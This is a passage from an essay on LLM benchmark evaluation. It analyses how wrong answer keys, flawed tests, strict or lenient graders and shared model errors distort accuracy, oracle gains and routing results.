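Each model appears to make 860 errors when it really makes 500. Of the 385 failures the models share, 361 (94%) come from wrong answer keys. The phi coefficient between the models' apparent errors is about 0.40, even though their real errors are independent.

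If both models have a real error rate of e and a share k of the answer keys is wrong, the covariance between their apparent errors is k(1 − k)(1 − 2e)², which grows as the models improve. With 4% of keys wrong, the correlation (phi) is 0.08 when the models err on 20% of items, 0.40 when they err on 5% and 0.79 when they err on 1%. Wrong answer keys could therefore explain some of the tendency for more accurate models to make more similar errors.

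The same goes for individual pairs, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra, which each made 35 errors on FinGREAT's 483 passages and shared 27 of them. If 28 of the keys were wrong and each model independently misread 1.7% of the passages, the counts would be about the same. There is no evidence that FinGREAT has that many wrong keys, but the only way to rule it out is to check the items themselves.

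### Six explanations for a shared failure

Several models may fail an item because it is hard or because they share a misconception. The benchmark may also be at fault, because the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, necessary material is missing, or the automatic scoring rejects correct answers. The most useful clue is whether the models give the same answer, different from the key's, or several different answers.

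| Explanation | What the models' answers look like | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard item | Scattered, and often different from run to run | Stronger models reach the key's answer |
| Common misconception | Mostly one answer other than the key's | An expert's own working supports the key |
| Wrong key | Mostly one answer other than the key's | An expert's own working supports the models |
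| Ambiguous question | Split between a few answers, or gathered on the most natural reading | Each answer is right under its own reading |
| Missing material | Scattered, with some models declining to answer | An expert can't answer it either |
| Faulty automatic scoring | Different in form from the key but equivalent to it | A check by hand finds the answers equal |

A physics question about starlight has a wrong answer key. It asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2, but the key gives −√2, which can't be right because 1 − cos θ is never negative. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer traced the mistake to the last step of the arithmetic.

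The other examples show up differently in the results. One question asks for an electron's time of flight but gives no distance or speed, and GPT-5.6-Sol replied that it couldn't choose between the three options. Another asks for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. On a question about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the key was √6P/18. These are equal, but the benchmark's scoring program gave the model no credit.

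When models share a misconception, their matching answers can make a correct answer key look wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, describe a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which goes badly because "it got full of ink". The model must say whether "it" means the pen or the coffee. Most of the models they tested got this wrong, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The key is right, but the question has only two options, so every model that missed it gave the same wrong answer.

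The clue can also fail to reveal a wrong key. If none of the options is right, the models may choose different answers, as they would on a hard question.

### How much a consensus against the key proves

Suppose 5% of the items on a four-option test are defective, and two models give the same non-key answer to 70% of those items. How likely is an item to be defective if both models give it the same non-key answer?

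When two models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the probability that the item is defective depends on how often this also happens on sound items. If each model errs on 10% of sound items, with unrelated errors and random choices among the three wrong options, they give the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or 0.33%, of them. If a test of 10,000 items has 350 defective items on which the models agree against the key, it also has about 31 sound ones, so an item on which they agree against the key is 92% likely to be defective.

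Now suppose the models' errors have a phi of 0.5, so that both err on 5.5% of sound items, and that when both err, a tempting option leads them to the same wrong answer 65% of the time. They then agree on a wrong answer for about 3.6% of sound items, or roughly 340 of them. The number of defective items with this pattern is still 350, so an item with the pattern is now only 51% likely to be defective. If only 1% of all items were defective, that probability would be about one in six.

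Adding more models doesn't solve this, because voting can't remove a misconception they all share. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models from six providers on 3,076 medical benchmark questions, and all twelve disagreed with the answer key on 107. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. If the models had picked at random among the non-key answers, that would have happened on about 20 questions, most of them from PubMedQA, where the only answers are yes, no and maybe.

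One PubMedQA question asks whether the Barthel index, a standard disability score, is enough alone to measure how stroke patients fare in the longer term. The answer key has yes, but all twelve models answered no. Other questions had answer options garbled by typing errors.

Nananukul and Kejriwal then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys. It was given each question, its options and its key, but not the other models' answers or how many of them were correct. A second model-based review, instructed to defend the published key, checked every key the audit flagged. A flag stood only if this review also rejected the key.

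| Questions | Audited | Flags that stood | Key wrong or outdated | Ambiguous, or another answer equally defensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 | 19 | 46 |
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| All twelve models right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 94 questions with a strong consensus, 59 (63%) kept their flags. That is between the 51% and 92% from the two calculations, but it may be too high, because no clinician checked the flags and Claude may share misconceptions with the twelve models. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore describe the questions as needing review, not as confirmed errors. Even if the audit is right, only a minority of the flagged questions have a wrong answer key, and the usual problem is that more than one answer is defensible.

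Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the ranking only by breaking one tie. Questions that every model misses lower all the scores equally, so they can't affect a ranking. They do lower the highest score any of these models could reach, here by 3.5 points.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, are more cautious about cases where models agree on an answer that differs from the key. They ran seven models on five multiple-choice benchmarks and flagged 140 questions, mainly to see whether doubtful keys affected their results. On two questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all seven runs chose the same option and the key listed a different one. The hand checks covered three suspicious questions, including one of these two. Only that one had independent support for the key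 being wrong. Of the others, one was ambiguous and one listed the same wrong option twice.

Their flags were also unevenly spread. MedXpertQA, on which the models averaged 49%, had 66 flags in 500 questions, while MedQA, on which they averaged 95%, had one in 500. The answer keys for harder questions may contain more errors, because fewer people can check them. But models also share more mistakes on hard questions, so the number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of wrong keys, and Wang and colleagues don't use it as one.

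### Audits of questions and answers

Vendrow and colleagues audited fifteen older benchmarks, including sets of school mathematics, logic and reading questions. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They expected the models to agree on a different answer when the key was wrong, but to disagree with one another when the question was badly written. They corrected the wrong keys and removed the badly written questions.

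In the fourteen text benchmarks, they corrected 26 wrong keys and removed 310 of 3,062 questions as badly written. Most of the removals came from three reading-comprehension sets, whose keys often listed only some of the acceptable answers. One question was, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A crowdworker had changed "is" to "isn't" to make a question the passage didn't answer. They also removed 352 of the 600 questions in the fifteenth benchmark, which is about images.

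On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faults in the items caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. Cleaning up the items also made the real failures easier to see. For example, when asked which of two events came second, several models answered with the first event more than 85% of the time.

These counts of faulty questions are lower bounds because the rule misses any faulty question on which every model matches the key. For example, all the models may read an ambiguous question the same way as the person who wrote the key.

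Reviewing only the questions that nearly every model fails saves work but misses more wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy: A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (McGee et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and reviewed only those that at most one model got right. Two of the reviewed questions had wrong keys, one of which listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. Both were on a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, where two wrong keys can change a model's score by up to 8 percentage points. The other reviewed questions were hard, depended on an image, or needed a result from an earlier question that the models hadn't seen. The review would have missed a wrong key that two or three models happened to match.

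The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues sorted failures by cause. Physicists reviewed 250 questions from four benchmarks on which the original scoring had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. They put down each rejection to the benchmark (a faulty question or key), to the grader (a correct answer marked wrong) or to the model:

| Benchmark | Scoring | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
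| HLE-Physics | LLM judge | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | Fixed rules | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Fixed rules | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Fixed rules and LLM judge | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections (4.8%) were due to model errors. Most grader errors came from the two benchmarks with purely rule-based scoring, which often fails to recognise an equivalent formula. Faults in extracting an answer from a model's text can have a similar effect. Experts also reviewed questions from two other benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, regardless of the model's answers. Adding those results gives 194 benchmark errors, 95 grader errors and 19 model errors, though the original grader's errors on these two benchmarks are unknown.

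These failures come from a single model, but another good model would probably have failed many of the same questions, because a wrong answer key or a rigid scoring program would have marked its correct answers wrong too.

Two reviewers sorted 196 of the 250 failures by whether the model, the benchmark or the grader was at fault. They agreed on 140, and a third review settled the other 56. In 34 of those 56, they disagreed only about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. The reviewers also saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which may have made them less likely to blame the model. But even if all 22 of those disputed cases had been model errors, most of the rejections would still have been the fault of the benchmark or the grader.

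### Audits of coding benchmarks

Most coding benchmarks use hidden tests as the answer key. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature, changes the code, and succeeds if the changed code passes the tests. Two models can write different programs that both work and still fail the same test, so models that share a failure may not have given the same answer.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description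 never mentions, so a working program that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then found similar faults there and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and engineers reviewing separately judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, which engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

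*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) went further and changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). That figure doesn't measure how many tasks were giving wrong results, because for 228 of the 391 repaired tasks, the main change was to the grading files or the description of the environment, such as running only the relevant tests instead of the whole suite. When instructions were repaired, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task had to solve the new version from its text alone.

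Here too, some suspicions were wrong, and the engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks that AI-assisted audits had marked. The rejected flags were most often claims that the instructions gave away the solution. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the final version, which leaves about four failures.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports a similar audit of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks. Of these, 28 needed revision. Two AI coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, agreed well on the main defect in each task, if any, with a kappa of 0.80. Three cheaper models, which judged only whether a task had a defect, reached kappas of 0.55 to 0.77. Like graders, the auditors may agree because they overlook the same defect.

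In what the paper calls task drift, a task's own reference solution no longer passes. The cheaper auditors agreed poorly on drift, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.41, but anyone can detect it by running that solution, without relying on the auditors' judgment.

### Faults that failures don't reveal

When a key is wrong and both models give the key's wrong answer, the table counts the item as a shared success. In the 10,000-item example, this happened on only one of the 400 items with wrong keys, because the models' errors were unrelated to the key's. In practice, the models and the person who wrote the key may choose the same tempting wrong answer, in which case an audit of failures won't find the mistake.

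An audit that checks only the questions a model fails can miss many faulty ones. In Ansari and colleagues' review of CMT-Benchmark, experts checked all 50 condensed matter physics questions and found 30 faulty. With the original questions and keys, GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all four attempts on only 14 questions, so it had passed at least 16 of the faulty ones at least once. An audit limited to those 14 failures would have missed them. Many of the faults were missing assumptions, and a model can often guess what the author intended.

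A model can pass a faulty task because it learned the fix in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. The model had evidently learned about the real change during training. If two models have both memorised a fix, they will both pass the task, which hides its fault.

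Tests that check too little can pass wrong solutions but don't fail correct ones, so examining failed runs doesn't reveal them. One SWE-Bench Pro task involved adding a cache, but the tests covered only its error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. Dan and colleagues ran one audit that compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and another that examined failed runs. The first flagged 161 tasks and the second flagged 54, including 39 that the first had not flagged.

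Other audits also look beyond failures. *TestJack* (2026) starts from programs that have passed a benchmark's official tests. An AI agent looks for code that the tests never ran and writes new tests to demonstrate any faults it finds. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM judges to check multiple-choice questions against 19 rules for writing exams, regardless of how models answered them. Accuracy tended to be lower on questions that broke several rules and higher on questions that appeared word for word online. Balepur and colleagues also found that repairing a benchmark can add faults. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam benchmark MMLU, includes extra options that a language model wrote to be wrong, but some were implausible and others were correct.

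Correcting only the items that models fail also biases the corrected scores upwards. A correction can turn a failure into a success or remove the failure, but undeserved successes remain uncorrected. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) audited every task in their Python benchmark, including those that models had passed, and then regraded 1,890 stored programs with the corrected tests. Their data can be used to measure the upward bias.

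| | Programs passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 1,720 | 91.0% |
| After correcting failures only | 1,807 | 95.6% |
| After correcting everything | 1,724 | 91.2% |

The audit turned 87 failures into passes and 83 passes into failures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Correcting only the failures would have cut the apparent error rate from 9.0% to 4.4%. Results for individual models changed a lot, and under the standard prompt the gap between the best and worst model grew from 11.9 to 23.7 points.

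The balance between the two kinds of correction will differ on other benchmarks. In an earlier stage of the same audit, the reviewer showed that the tests for 59 of 138 tasks accepted an incorrect program, and the tests for 28 required something the task description didn't state. A benchmark with strict tests and few loose ones would have less of this bias.

The same objection applies to the corrected physics scores for the four benchmarks in which only failed questions were audited. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after reviewers removed 86 of the 202 questions, all from among those the model had failed in the audit run. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95.5 correct answers, which would be 82% of the remaining 116, so the removals alone could account for the whole increase. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but nobody checked the 104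 questions the model had passed for faults.

Using one model's failures to choose which questions to remove can also favour that model over others. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5% on PHYBench, behind Claude Fable 5 at 39.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46.5%. Afterwards it led with 90.2%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 89.9% and Claude Fable 5 at 87.6%. Most of the change probably comes from replacing a scoring program that rejected equivalent formulas. But the reviewers removed only faulty questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and kept any that only the other two had failed.

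A fairer audit would review every item that any of the compared models failed and a random sample of those they all passed, without telling the reviewers which was which. The medical audit came close to this by including 60 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly, and it flagged none of them. But its auditor was another language model, which would have missed any error it shared with the twelve models and the answer key, so a human expert needs to review at least part of the sample.

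## What complementary errors say about models and benchmarks

If two models fail on different items, each could in principle correct the other's errors. Grader A alone is right on 80% of items, while the complementary pair from the 200-item example has an oracle accuracy of 98%. Someone who always knew which grader to believe would make 4 errors instead of A's 40.

The gain depends on the 82 items where the two graders disagree. A is right on 46 of these and B on 36, so always believing A is right on 56% of them. A method of choosing between the graders has to beat 56% on these items to improve on A alone, and it needs 80% to bring overall accuracy to 90%. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban derive a general version of this break-even point in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026).

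Much of the evidence comes from research on routing, where software picks one model to answer each question. These papers often call models complementary whenever one is right and another is wrong. That can happen even when the models' errors coincide more often than they would if they were independent. For example, the correlated version of A and B still has an oracle accuracy of 85%, five points above A's accuracy.

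### The all-wrong ceiling

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how much a pool of models could gain from perfect choices. The limit is the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every model in the pool fails. A router or a majority vote can only return an answer that one of the models gave, so it must be wrong on all of those questions. Its accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the all-wrong rate, which gives:

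largest possible gain over the best model = best model's error rate − all-wrong rate

On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 problems. The best model failed 16.4% of the problems and the all-wrong rate was 5.2%, so perfect choices could add 11.2 points. Chen made the same calculation for competitive programming and for GPQA-Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions:

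| | Mathematics | Programming | Science, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Best model | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| All-wrong rate | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Oracle accuracy | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Largest possible gain | 11.2 points | 9.6 points | 15.4 points |

These rates are based on few events. The 95% confidence interval for the all-wrong rate is 3.0% to 8.1% in mathematics and 2.6% to 17.6% in programming, where there were only five problems that every model got wrong. The ceiling doesn't apply to a system that reads the models' answers and then writes a new one.

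The 100% oracle accuracy for science is less impressive than it looks. If 52 models guessed at random on a four-option question, there would be about a one in three million chance that all of them missed it. Their oracle accuracy would be practically 100%, although each model would be right only a quarter of the time. Oracle accuracy therefore rises with the number of models and the chance of guessing correctly.

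Chen tested the effect of the format by removing the options and having 18 models answer the same science questions in their own words. A panel of five LLM judges decided by majority whether each answer matched the reference. All 18 models failed the same 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, an all-wrong rate of 12.7%. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% with options to 51% without them.

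Chen attributes the change to the format, since the questions are the same. The loss of lucky guesses must explain part of it, but the pool of models was also smaller, and removing models can only raise the all-wrong rate. That rate also depends on how many judges must approve an answer. It would be 3.8% if one were enough and 24.1% if all five had to approve.

Wrong answer keys may also inflate the all-wrong count more when questions have no answer options. A wrong key on a mathematics problem will usually cause every model in the pool to be marked wrong. On a four-option question, at least one of 52 models will probably choose the wrong key's option by chance, which removes the question from the count. The programming figure is somewhat less exposed to this problem because Chen kept only problems whose own accepted solution passed the tests.

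### Three models with the same pairwise tables

For two models, the joint correctness table contains the all-wrong rate. For three or more, the tables for all the pairs don't determine it. Chen proves this with two imaginary pools of three models. Here they are with 100 items each:

| | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 25 | 0 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 75 |
| Exactly two wrong | 75 | 0 |
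| All three wrong | 0 | 25 |
| Errors by each model | 50 | 50 |
| Shared failures for each pair | 25 | 25 |
| Oracle accuracy | 100% | 75% |

In both pools, each model is wrong half the time and every pair has a phi of 0, so any measure calculated from pairs is the same for both. Yet the first pool has perfect oracle accuracy and the second doesn't. A majority vote reverses their order. If there are only two possible verdicts, the vote is right on 25% of items in the first pool, because two wrong models usually outvote the one that is right, and on 75% in the second.

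The same problem appears in real data. Chen used the tetrachoric correlations between pairs of models to predict that all 67 models would fail the same 2.1% of MATH-500 problems, and the actual rate was about 2.5 times that. The prediction was accurate for two models but fell further short as the pool grew. A small group of problems that every model fails, either because they are very hard or because their answer keys are wrong, would produce this pattern. It is better to count the all-wrong items directly, which takes no more data than calculating the correlations.

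### Knowing which model to believe

Chen tested routers on a smaller pool of 15 models and a mixture of four fairly easy benchmarks, where the best model was right on 92.3% of questions and oracle accuracy was 96.7%. The best router used the wording and subject of each question to predict which models would answer it correctly. It was right on 90.6% of held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. That is 9% of the available gain, and the confidence interval includes zero.

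Two more elaborate routers did worse than the best model alone. In a fourth test, GPT-5-mini read each question and a summary of every model's strengths, and always picked the model that was best overall.

Other studies find the same difficulty with different pools. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested eight small models on four benchmarks. Oracle accuracy was 9.7 to 30.7 points above the best model, but the strongest router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gap. They distinguish whether any model in the pool answers correctly from whether the question contains any sign of which model will. A router's failure doesn't prove that there is no such sign, because a better router might find it.

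*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best versions were 10.6 to 29.4 points below oracle accuracy, and the top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. The routers had mostly learned which models are strong overall. This helps little on questions that only a few models get right, because those few are often not the strongest ones. Such questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to oracle accuracy. Combining ten times as much training data with larger text encoders and more thorough training raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average.

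Voting requires no prediction, but it works poorly when the models differ in quality. Chen tried all 455 groups of three models from the pool of 15. On MMLU-Pro, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Voting worked better when the models were about equally accurate, with three such models beating three separate answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points.

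There is less evidence about choosing between graders. *VidRouteBench* (2026), which is mainly about video-generating models, applied its analysis to twelve closed models on the grading benchmark RewardBench and found almost no specialisation that a router could predict.

### Strict and lenient graders

Two graders can also look complementary because one is much stricter than the other. In the extreme case, one rejects everything and the other passes everything. The 2025 results of Recchia and colleagues on GPQA Diamond Plus, the science set in *FindTheFlaws*, include a milder example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the stricter grader, catching 96% of the flawed solutions but passing only 38% of the sound ones, while GPT-4o caught 75% and passed 66%. This difference in strictness can make it look as though Claude is good at finding errors and GPT-4o is good at recognising sound work.

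Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, offers a simpler reading. Suppose a grader has some degree of doubt about every solution and rejects those for which the doubt passes a threshold. Flawed solutions raise more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the groups, called d′, measures how well the grader tells them apart, and the threshold measures how strict it is. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, then:

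d′ = z(share of flawed solutions rejected) − z(share of sound solutions rejected)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the curve. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, d′ is 1.73 − 0.31, or about 1.4. For GPT-4o it is 0.67 + 0.41, or about 1.1. Claude was somewhat better at telling sound from flawed work and much stricter. On these assumptions, an equally strict GPT-4o would have caught about 94% of the flawed solutions and passed about 32% of the sound ones, and most of the apparent division of labour between the two graders would disappear.

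A grader can become much stricter without getting better at catching errors. *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. The researchers varied only the labels on the evidence and the level of detail in the verification claims in the accompanying text. As those claims became more detailed, one grader's false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%. The five graders together caught over 99% of the planted errors throughout.

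An overly strict grader may reject work for leaving out routine steps. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes one that rejected a valid proof about stability because the proof used a standard approximation without deriving it. Models built for checking can also have very uneven error rates. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, AceMath-7B-RM passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

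### How pooling reverses the correlation

Suppose a strict grader and a lenient one each judge 100 sound and 100 flawed solutions. The strict grader wrongly rejects 40 sound solutions and wrongly passes 4 flawed ones. The lenient grader wrongly rejects 4 and wrongly passes 40. Suppose also that they find the same solutions doubtful, so the smaller set of errors always lies inside the larger one:

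| | Sound | Flawed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Only the strict grader right | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Only the lenient grader right | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Phi | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Phi is 0.25 among both the sound solutions and the flawed ones. This is the highest value possible when one grader errs on 40% of items and the other on 4%, so the errors overlap as much as they can within each group. Over all 200 solutions, each grader errs on 22%, and independent errors would give 9.7 shared failures. There are only 8, so phi is slightly negative.

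The covariance changes sign when the two groups are combined because the graders' error rates move in opposite directions from one group to the other. Within each group, the covariance is 0.024. On sound solutions, the strict grader's error rate is 18 points above its own average and the lenient grader's is 18 points below its own, and on flawed solutions the reverse is true. This difference between the groups adds −0.18², or −0.0324, to the covariance, which brings the total to −0.0084.

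Oracle accuracy is 96%, 18 points higher than either grader's accuracy, but the verdicts alone are not enough to reach it. In all 72 disagreements, the strict grader's verdict is FLAWED and the lenient grader's is CORRECT. Half of those solutions are sound and half are flawed, so choosing the right verdict still requires determining whether each solution is sound, which was the graders' original task.

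Adjusting one grader's threshold would be more useful than choosing between the two graders. Both have a d′ of about 2.0. Under the bell-curve assumption, a grader with that d′ and a threshold midway between theirs would be right on about 84% of the solutions, six percentage points more than either. The pair still has some value for sorting solutions into correct, incorrect and needing review. When the graders agree, they are right on 120 of 128 solutions, and a person can review the 72 on which they disagree.

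Counting disagreements in each direction exposes this kind of false complementarity. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict rule-based checker with a small LLM judge on 400 answers to mathematics problems. They disagreed on 59, and in every case the judge accepted the answer and the checker rejected it. If two graders notice different faults, each should reject some flawed solutions that the other accepts.

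The published totals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are compatible with anything from no shared errors to shared errors on 19% of the solutions. Pooling sound and flawed solutions wouldn't by itself make the correlation between the two graders' errors negative, because both made more errors on sound solutions than on flawed ones. If their errors were independent within each group, the pooled phi would be about 0.06.

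### Several skills in one benchmark

Complementary errors that remain after this check are evidence about the benchmark as well as the models. If two models reliably make errors on the same items less often than they would if their errors were independent, then different items are hard for each model, as with programs written by different methods.

Suppose half of a test is algebra and half is geometry. Model A gets 90% of the algebra and 60% of the geometry right, while model B gets 60% of the algebra and 90% of the geometry right, so both score 75%. If their errors are independent within each topic, both models are wrong on 4% of the questions, compared with 6.25% if their errors were independent across the whole test. The phi correlation between their errors is −0.12.

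This gain is much easier to achieve than the one from strict and lenient graders. Sending algebra to A and geometry to B gives 90% accuracy, compared with an oracle accuracy of 96%, and anyone can see whether a question is about algebra. Choosing correctly between a strict and a lenient grader would depend on whether the solution is sound, which nobody can see before grading it.

For the same reason, neither model is better in general. If 70% of the questions were algebra, A would score 81% and B 69%, and with 70% geometry the scores would swap. The ranking depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark happens to include. This is a validity problem, because the total score is a weighted average of at least two abilities, and the weights may be unrelated to how people will use the models. Reporting a separate score for each topic would avoid it.

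Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, found a similar pattern in a real pool of models. Fourteen models answered 294 questions of seven types, such as mathematics, coding and extracting data from documents, in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran every question twice and counted an answer as right only if it was right both times. The best model got 245 questions right, and for 29 of those it missed, at least one other model was right. Using one fixed model for each type of task recovered 21 of the 29. Choosing by language as well recovered two more.

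Lee used the same questions to choose the best model for each task type and to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions. Each task type also came from a single dataset, so a model's advantage might come from the dataset's format rather than the skill it tests. Five different models ranked first across ten ways of scoring or dividing the results, though some of those changes in first place could be chance, because the top two models were never more than 2.7 points apart.

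A benchmark can test more than one skill even when two models' errors on it are positively correlated. If 20 questions that both models fail are added to the algebra and geometry test, phi rises from −0.12 to 0.12, although the models are just as specialised as before. Those 20 questions might have wrong answer keys. A breakdown by topic can therefore reveal specialisation that the overall correlation doesn't show.

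### Luck and exposure to the test

Models often give different answers when rerun, and this alone can raise oracle accuracy. Two copies of one model that each have an independent 50% chance of getting any question right would have an oracle accuracy of 75%, despite their equal skill. To check for this effect, one can pick the better model for each item from one run and score that choice on another. *VidRouteBench* did this for its video models, and 47% of the apparent gain remained.

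The share due to luck varies widely. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained one model five times, changing only the random seed, and found an apparent oracle gain of 11.3 points on geometry problems. Randomly redistributing the right and wrong answers among the five versions reproduced 9.6 of those points. Luck mattered much less in the larger pool that Lu and colleagues studied. About 93% of the gap between the best router and oracle accuracy remained when each model was scored by the majority of ten attempts at each question instead of a single attempt.

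Faulty scoring can have a similar effect if it affects models differently. In an early version of Chen's analysis, the program that extracted answers misread those of the wordier models and got the accuracy of one, Llama 4 Maverick, wrong by 26 points. Reading a sample of the answers where only one model was marked wrong would reveal such scoring errors.

A model may also succeed where others fail because the test items were in its training data. If two models were trained on different parts of a benchmark, their errors will look complementary even if their skills are identical. In Lee's study, seven of the eight improvable questions that a fixed choice by task type didn't recover were coding problems. Those problems dated from early 2025, before most of the models finished training, and Lee did not control for exposure. The remaining differences could therefore reflect coding skill or memory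 of particular problems.

Testing both models on new items of the same type that were written after their training ended can separate these explanations. One model's advantage should disappear on the new items if it comes from memory, but carry over if it comes from skill. If no new items are available, changing the numbers or names in the old ones is a weaker substitute, since a model may still remember the method. The new items need to be about as hard as the old ones, and the gap between the two models should be compared across the old and new items, because both models may score lower on unfamiliar questions.

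## When the grader shares mistakes with the model it grades

Shared errors have a more direct effect when one of the two models grades the other. If grader A answers every question itself and marks B's answer right when the two match, A's answers, including the wrong ones, serve as the answer key.

B gets credit for the items both models get right and for those on which both give the same wrong answer. Its true accuracy also counts the items both get right, but adds those that only B gets right. Subtracting one from the other gives the bias:

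measured accuracy − true accuracy = rate of identical wrong answers − rate at which only B is right

The bias therefore depends entirely on the items A gets wrong. B gains a mark each time it repeats A's mistake and loses one each time it avoids the mistake by answering correctly. Here is the result for the three 200-item tables, if 60% of shared failures are identical wrong answers:

| | Correlated | Independent | Complementary |
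|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 140 | 120 | 114 |
| Same wrong answer | 18 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Only B right | 10 | 30 | 36 |
| B's true accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| B's measured accuracy | 79% | 63% | 58.2% |
| Bias | +4 points | −12 points | −16.8 points |

All three versions of B are equally accurate, but the one that shares the most mistakes with A scores 20.8 points higher than the one that shares the fewest. Matching is also symmetric, so if the correlated B graded A, A would score 79% too. We therefore can't tell from these scores which model is better.

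If A's and B's errors were independent and evenly spread over the wrong options, A would underrate every model that does better than guessing. Where A is wrong, such a model would give the right answer more often than A's wrong answer. Inflated scores from this kind of grader are therefore a sign of shared wrong answers. A's errors also limit how high very accurate models can score. A perfect model would score 80%, which is A's own accuracy, and a model that is right on 95% of items could score at most 85%.

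### One model's answers as the key

Kim and colleagues tried this method on the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards. The judges were the most accurate model from each company on HELM and the most accurate model of each architecture on Hugging Face. They scored the other models against each judge's answers, then compared those scores with the ones from the real answer key. Judges tended to inflate the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, and to underrate more accurate ones.

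The judge overrates weaker models because it shares wrong answers with them. It would underrate stronger models even without shared wrong answers, because it can't reward a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. This is a problem for anyone who uses an established model to grade a newer and better one.

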